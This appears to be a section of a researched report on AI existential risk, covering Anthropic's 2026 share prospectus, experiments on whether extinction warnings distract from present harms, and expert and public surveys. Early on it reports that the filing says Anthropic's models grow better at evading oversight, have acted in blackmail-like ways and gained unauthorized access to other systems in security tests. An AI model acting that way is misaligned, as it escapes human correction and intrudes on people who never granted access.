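Anthropic had to describe the danger to prospective investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, the prospectus that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. On the cover, the company explains that it is a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

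Anthropic lists among the risks the possibility that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds that people inside the company share this concern, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company also admits its models are getting better at evading oversight, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail, and in four cases gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests.

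The length of the warnings also drew attention. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. But the page count is a poor measure of how worried Anthropic is about extinction. Many of the risk factors concern ordinary business problems, such as losing key staff, running short of computing power or depending on a few large customers. By Mills's figures, Anthropic used 69,800 words, while Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 even though it had no comparable threat to humanity to explain.

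The disclosure is also weak evidence of sincerity, because the law requires companies to list serious risks. After years of public warnings, leaving this one out would have invited lawsuits from investors. Before the filing, a writer for The State of AI predicted that lawyers would describe the risk of extinction in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. The prediction was partly right. One passage warns that an accident at any AI company could lead to a public backlash and sweeping new rules that hurt Anthropic's business, but the filing also keeps the word "existential".

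If fear of extinction attracted investors, Anthropic had a strong reason to emphasize it in its prospectus. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, plays down the danger "quite a lot", and tries to sound like a normal business. This is only modest evidence against the stronger form of the claim that extinction warnings are advertising, because lawyers make every prospectus cautious.

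Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk and potential are together, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point, because the company courts business customers by emphasizing safety. A customer who thinks AI is dangerous has a reason to pay more for a careful supplier. This is more plausible than Serazio's inference that AI powerful enough to cause extinction can handle email, because the customer is buying protection from the danger instead of being impressed by it. This appeal would also help Anthropic much more than a rival without its reputation for caution.

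A separate doubt is that the company's business depends on approaching the danger it warns about, even if its leaders sincerely believe in that danger. It told investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that the returns on safety spending are unclear and that it must keep releasing new models to stay competitive. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as getting AI to build better AI, with the company expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had called for a slowdown partly because AI was being used to build better AI.

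Anthropic has accepted losses over other principles. Nolan reports that the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, after which President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and drive away customers. This makes it harder to believe that everything Anthropic says about ethics is marketing, but because the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, it is only indirect evidence that the company's extinction warnings are sincere.

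### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

The charge that extinction warnings distract from other harms would matter even if every warning were sincere. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes both the editorial and newspaper critics who thought believers were obsessed with one catastrophe to the exclusion of others.

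The charge implies that people who hear about extinction will worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with hypotheses registered in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. They divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines with opening paragraphs about extinction, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that they would all read alike.

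Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the number of tests. By convention, researchers take a result seriously if this figure is below 0.05.

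| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
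| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's worry about existential risk by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. People in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

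One result supports the distraction charge. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce this result, and from its published figures, a fall of more than about 0.2 points in that study's population looks unlikely. A small distraction effect on this measure remains possible, but it would be much smaller than the displacement critics describe.

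*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites the study as evidence that people who worry about one danger from AI generally worry more about the others. The increase of 0.18 in the first study fits that pattern, but the weaker results in the third leave it far from certain. In the November lawsuit, for example, the plaintiffs moved from hacked websites to the end of humanity within a few pages and used each to make the other more alarming.

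But people can rate every danger on a list highly, while parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space. Kayser-Bril's claim is about legislators, so a survey of the public cannot refute it. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines read once, so they don't show what years of coverage might do.

### What newer experiments add

Extinction warnings also seem to be a poor way to rouse the public, which makes them an unlikely distraction from other harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization*, a summary of the same work, reports that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and that existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers work for organizations that want the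 public to engage with AI policy, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. The groups behind the November lawsuit also chose not to lead with extinction, perhaps by instinct. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) goes on to mention bioweapons and cyberattacks instead. But a message that fails to mobilize people can still frighten them or convince them that AI is powerful.

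*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Afterwards, their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development was 70%. These people had chosen to attend, so their views may differ greatly from those of other audiences. The survey also had no comparison group, and its questions did not cover present harms, so it can't show whether extinction warnings distract from those harms.

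Other researchers have concentrated on the economy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not divided voters more. They examined what people know about automation and what they believe about AI's economic effects. In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a trial of 1,500 people, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*. Some would watch a video on how technology replaces workers, others one on how it makes workers more productive, and a control group one on an unrelated economics topic. The plan includes questions on regulation and redistribution but no message about extinction, and the registry entry has no results.

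None of these experiments compares people who hear a promise of enormous wealth, people who hear a warning of extinction, people who hear both and people who hear neither. Hoes and Gilardi came closest, but they showed the hopeful and frightening headlines to separate groups. Researchers running a study with all four groups could ask participants what they would pay for a company's shares or products, and whether they would support rules that exempt small firms. They could also have participants divide a fixed budget between present and future dangers, which would test for distraction better than separate ratings do. In their second study, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how powerful they thought AI was, which is relevant to the first step of the advertising charge, but their published article does not report the answers.

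## What surveys of experts find

Most AI researchers who answer surveys expect advanced AI to do more good than harm, and most also see at least a 5% chance that it leads to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many people who do not run AI companies therefore hold both views. The surveys are better evidence of what experts believe than of what will happen, because small changes in wording shift the answers and experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

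### AI researchers in 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, when the research group AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those with working email addresses.

There has been a later round, but its results are hard to find. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, the forum user AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon. By January 2026, AI Impacts had posted a guide to its methods on its blog, but no new results.

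In the 2023 survey, respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good ("e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing") to extremely bad ("e.g. human extinction"). Someone who answered 20%, 40%, 20%, 12% and 8% would count as an optimist, because the two good outcomes total more than the two bad ones, but would still give an 8% chance to something like extinction.

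Many respondents gave mixed answers. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median respondent gave 10% to the best outcome and 5% to the worst. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports medians of 20% and 5% from a similar survey in 2016. The typical researcher therefore seems to have become less hopeful without becoming more afraid. These answers don't show how many researchers expect explosive growth, since people can flourish through better health or more freedom as well as higher incomes.

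Researchers disagreed about what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. This is roughly what we should expect if the claims about economic gains and existential risk conflict over when to build advanced AI, but hardly at all over whether to make it safe.

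### What a median of 5% means

Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | People who answered | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
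| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is 16.2%, as in the first row of the table. If the most worried researcher answered 90% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 22.2% but the median would still be 5%.

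A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or more, and at least half answered 5% or less. Researchers did not all agree on 5%, since the middle half of their answers to the first question spanned 19 percentage points. The median also does not mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction.

The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean is more useful to a decision-maker who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right. The choice matters in Jones's model, where people with a risk aversion coefficient of 2 should accept a one-time risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for growth of 10% a year. The median estimate is almost exactly at that limit, while the mean is more than three times as high.

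Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the event in the second row of the table can't be more likely than the event in the first. Yet the people asked about it gave higher numbers. No individual was inconsistent, because each person saw only one of the three questions. The mention of losing control probably made a disaster easier to picture.

More troublingly, the same respondents gave different estimates depending on the question. When they divided 100% among five outcomes, they gave the extremely bad one 9% on average. On the direct questions, their average was between 14% and 19%. They answered the five-outcome question on the assumption that machines would surpass humans at everything, which should have raised their estimates if it had any effect.

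Other groups have been even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be harder to sway. Still, a difference between 5% and 10% in surveys like these is too small to support a firm conclusion.

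### The same experts on gains and catastrophe

Newer evidence comes from a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and the institute asks the public many of the same questions. The panelists put in more effort than most people who answer surveys. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gives a median time of 44 minutes per survey.

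In the summer of 2026, the panel answered two surveys, one on catastrophes and one on benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the first. Both surveys used the slow and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 from the institute's study of growth forecasts. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Forecast | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
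|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert also expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth. So if AI advances rapidly, the typical expert considers explosive growth in 2050, by the looser definition, about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by that year. These medians come from separate surveys, though, so the same person need not hold both views.

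These answers fit Jones's point that the gains and the danger are correlated, since both increase with the speed of progress. It is not obvious whether the added gains outweigh the added danger. Going from slow to rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the chance of catastrophe by 2100. In a world of eight billion people, that is at least 64 million expected deaths (8% of 800 million). Rapid progress would save 1.15 million people a year from the three diseases in 2050, and at that rate it would take about 56 years to save 64 million. This comparison leaves out cancer and everything else AI might cure, but it also counts extinction as killing only a tenth of humanity.

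The 10% figure applies only if progress is rapid, so it is not the experts' overall estimate. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but a reader objected that this misreported the experts' answers.

The 10% is also not directly comparable with the 5% from 2023, because the panel's question includes disasters from which humanity could recover and excludes a permanent loss of control in which few people died.

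"Catastrophic" can mean something much milder still. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in damage, and a single bad hurricane can cause that much.

The panel has raised its estimate of AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Respondents used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50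 to 7.89. Experts now see a 35% chance that AI will reach one of the top two levels, which is close to the hypothetical 40% chance of transformative AI used earlier. A high score could reflect either prosperity or disaster.

### Experts and the public

Experts are much more hopeful than the public about AI's economic effects. The best-known comparison comes from a survey of over 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts by the Pew Research Center, which does not sell AI or campaign about it. The figures here come from the published summary of podcaster Robert Wiblin's September 2025 interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society.

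| View | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI is very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI is very likely to make people happier | 22% | 6% |

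Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also reports that 64% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Experts therefore have more reservations than the top rows of the table suggest. Many expect fewer jobs, and hardly any think AI is very likely to make people happier.

The results also depend on which experts take part. According to Wiblin's summary, 63% of the men working in AI foresaw a positive future, compared with 36% of the women. At those rates, a group that was 80% male would be 58% positive, while one with equal numbers of men and women would be just under 50% positive.

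In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers blamed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings of AI research. But 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, which suggests that most of them don't think the worry itself is foolish.

Anthropic made a similar comparison in August 2026, using its own staff instead of outside experts. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of these staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

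Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. The economists in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by contrast, disagreed about growth mostly because they had different views of how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

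A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports samples of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. It also reports that when the researchers entered people's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median growth rate for 2030 was 17.1% for the staff and 5.4% for the public. Respondents did not forecast these rates themselves. Even 5.4% is about twice what any group in the Karger study expected when asked about growth directly, which suggests that the model produces very fast growth from fairly modest beliefs about AI.

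Anthropic had a clear interest in the result, and it published the survey ten days before the date of its share prospectus. People who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to want to work there. Charles Jones is one of the survey's five authors, but none of its four key findings is about extinction. If Anthropic published how likely 1,334 employees think a catastrophe is, that would be much better evidence of what insiders believe than posts by a few of them.

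### Who answers, and what they know

Self-selection can distort a survey more than wording can. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people attending a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book put existential risk from AI at 50.5% on average before it began. AI researchers had averaged 16.2% on a similar question. Some of the gap may be due to wording, since the Harvard question specified that AI development would be "unimpeded", but people who go to an event about extinction are also more likely to be worried about it already.

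Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by keeping their invitation vague and paying people to respond, and they found no sign of a large bias. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of AI that is smarter than humans, so campaigners are unlikely to have dominated the survey. But the results should be read with caution, because most respondents estimated the risk of extinction without having given the subject much thought.

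Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, paid for the survey. They may have welcomed high estimates, but the researchers have made the questions and the anonymized answers public, so skeptics can check them. Even if every researcher who didn't reply thought the danger was zero, about 1,560 published AI researchers would still have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. That number shows that the worry extends well beyond a few company leaders, but not that most of the field shares it.

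Knowing more about the arguments might change people's estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Its survey found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether they became worried by learning about the arguments or looked into them because they were already worried.

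Experts have a poor record of predicting AI's progress. In 2022, the combined forecast of AI Impacts respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to outdo people at every task by 2060. A year later, that date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The 2023 respondents also gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and the proof that Mowshowitz reported came after three years.

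The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made similar errors. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a recent set of the test's questions. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before that survey closed, an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours.

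In the panel's forecasts, faster progress increases both the gains and the danger. If the experts have underestimated how fast AI will advance, their forecasts of both are probably too low. Their economic forecasts could still be about right, though, if Narayanan is correct that people take decades to put new abilities to use.

People skilled at building AI are not necessarily skilled at predicting its effects on the world. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 0.38% among superforecasters. The superforecasters had the best record on ordinary political questions, but no group has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

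The panelists' written explanations in 2026 show that much of their disagreement was about how people would respond to AI. Forecasters of all kinds thought that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity, a political question that experience training neural networks does little to help answer.

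## What polls of the public find

Far more Americans worry about AI than welcome it, and in September 2026 nearly three quarters said they were at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. Yet when a pollster asked voters a few months earlier to name their two most important issues, only 6% named AI. These results are compatible, because a person can worry about AI and still consider two other issues more important. Pollsters also ask whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and what people expect to gain from it.

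### Whether the benefits outweigh the risks

Net-assessment questions ask people whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks or harms. The Washington Times (2026) reported one from NBC News, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), Gallup (2026) and Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) each include one. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers a similar question about feelings, and Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports Australians' views.

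| Poll (all 2026) | Who answered | Question | Positive | Middle answer | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, 27 Feb–3 March | 1,000 registered voters | Do AI's benefits outweigh its costs, or the reverse? | 34% | None reported | 57% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 34% | None | 55% |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 adults | Does AI do more good or more harm? | 9% | 52% | 39% |
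| Verasight, 13–18 May | 1,000 adults | Agree or disagree: "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks" | 35% | 27% | 37% |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Lowy Institute | Australians | Do AI's potential benefits outweigh its potential risks to society, or the reverse? | 34% | None | 64% |

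Gallup and Quinnipiac asked similar questions, but Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of good and harm, and just over half did. Gallup's positive share was 25 points lower than Quinnipiac's and its negative share 16 points lower, which suggests that many people who pick a side when they have to don't feel strongly about it. Verasight also offered a middle answer, but 35% still chose the positive one. That may be because Verasight asked only whether people agreed with a favorable statement, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are given.

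A "don't know" option has a similar effect. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 people in August 2025, 25% said the benefits of AI for society were greater than the drawbacks, 36% said the drawbacks were greater, 20% said they were about equal, and 19% said they didn't know. A headline could accurately report either that "only a quarter" of Americans see more benefits than drawbacks or that only about a third see more drawbacks.

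The economist Max Roser checked whether any finding holds despite these differences in wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares the Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac surveys with two others, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. In all five, more Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one. Strong views were even more heavily negative. When Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October 2026, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

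Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random and left out opt-in polls, which draw on online panels anyone can join. He did so because 20% of Americans under 30 agreed in one opt-in poll that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% agreed when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. This rule excludes YouGov, whose opt-in panel provides much of the evidence on extinction below. YouGov weights its samples to match the population, and errors from opt-in sampling may stay fairly constant from one poll to the next, so its trends are probably more reliable than its exact percentages.

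Pew has asked its question since 2021, when 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited. The share was 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has hardly changed since; it is now 52%. But it has changed considerably in two age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

The warnings of September 2026 made little difference to how people answered this kind of question either. At the end of that month, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% said it would do more good than harm, almost the same as in March. This is not very surprising, since people can find a chatbot useful every day and still think that a later system might kill them. Opinion has moved much further in Australia, where the share of people who think the risks of AI outweigh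 the benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026.

Worldwide figures are far more positive. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 59% of people in 2025 thought AI products and services offer more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. The surveys cover more than 30 countries, and people in Indonesia and China are much more favorable than people in Japan. The phrase "products and services" also suggests everyday tools, such as translation apps, more than superintelligence. The 59% therefore doesn't contradict the American polls, which describe an unusually wary country.

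### How many people fear extinction

The longest series of polls on extinction began in April 2023, just after the open letter that called for a six-month pause. YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race". Of these, 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

Critics objected that earlier questions could have frightened people. Before this question, respondents had considered whether AI would overtake human intelligence and had read about its "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the question about a pause later. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, then listed AI among nine possible causes, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human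 race, which only 10% did. The result was almost identical to the first poll's, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

So the order of the questions didn't cause the fear. But the same poll shows that people need little reason to call themselves concerned, since a quarter were at least somewhat concerned about extinction by alien invasion. AI ranked fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

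Naming a threat also makes people worry more. Before they saw the list, only 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending. After they saw it, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, though that is just one of the ways it could end. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 showed a similar pattern.

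YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about extinction by AI had fallen from 46% to 37% by March 2025. It rose to 43% in June, in a poll of 1,112 people with a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll was about as precise, the margin of error for the change between the two polls is nearly 6 points, so the 6-point rise barely exceeds it. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned.

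Several other pollsters covered the subject in 2026. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes an early-summer poll of registered voters. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarizes a poll that Politico commissioned in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of September.

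| Poll | When | Who answered | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | The same | 43% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
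| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | See at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | At least somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

The 27% and 73% figures could both be accurate for the same public. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, as the median AI researcher did in 2023, has good reason to be concerned but should not call extinction likely.

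The choice between "concerned" and "likely" doesn't always matter much. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 46% were concerned about it. For an act of God, 62% thought it likely and 42% were concerned, so many people thought it likely but were not concerned. Other details of wording probably widened the gap in 2026. Quinnipiac asked about something that AI "could potentially" threaten, which commits people to very little. The Argument also polled voters before the September warnings, while Quinnipiac polled adults after them, so nobody can tell from these two polls how much of the difference is due to the news.

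Politico's 63% consists of 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The poll measured how large people thought the risk was, not how they felt about it, so it doesn't support the word "terrified". "Moderate" also has no number attached, and one person might use it for a 2% chance and another for a 40% chance. The answers therefore can't be compared with the experts' estimates or with the cutoffs in Charles Jones's models.

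Two more polls from that month are often mentioned alongside these, but they asked about broader dangers. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which could range from hacking a bank to causing extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a survey for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. The risks of AI, which include lost jobs and misinformation, were called very serious by 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

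Quinnipiac's figure also measures concerns other than misalignment. When the pollster asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government.

### Who worries most

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity, at 42% and 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%. Overall concern is now higher than the 43% of June 2025, unless moderates worry much less than conservatives do. The most likely explanation is that people take their views from politicians, since President Trump has played down the danger, but the change could also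 reflect distrust of AI companies or of the government that oversees them.

The gap is smaller in Politico's poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. The two groups were equally likely to call destruction almost certain.

In 2023, concern also varied with age and use of AI. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about extinction by AI, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Young people were also more worried about several other threats, including asteroids, but not about nuclear weapons. Among people who often used AI tools, 63% were worried, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This is some evidence against the view that the fear comes from ignorance of the technology, but young people used AI more, and the poll did not separate the effect of age from the effect of use.

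Older people may also be less impressed by AI. In a poll for The Economist in late May and early June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans aged 45 and over thought AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning. Under a third thought it was as good or better, compared with nearly half of younger adults. People who think AI reasons badly have less reason to expect it to cause extinction or create enormous wealth.

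In Politico's poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they are saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, as some critics argue. Even so, Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### What people expect to gain

The public seems to expect more from AI in science and medicine than in the economy. CBS News reported that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 65.9% agreed AI would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits". But in the Pew survey that compared experts with the public, 21% of the public expected AI to be good for the economy, less than half the share who expected it to improve medical care.

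Most of the economic pessimism seems to be about jobs. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, while 5% expected more. Workers seem less alarmed about their own industry. In June 2025, YouGov found that 31% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs there, down from 48% in August 2024. People may believe that AI will mostly take other people's jobs, or they may find it easier to imagine large losses across the country over 20 years.

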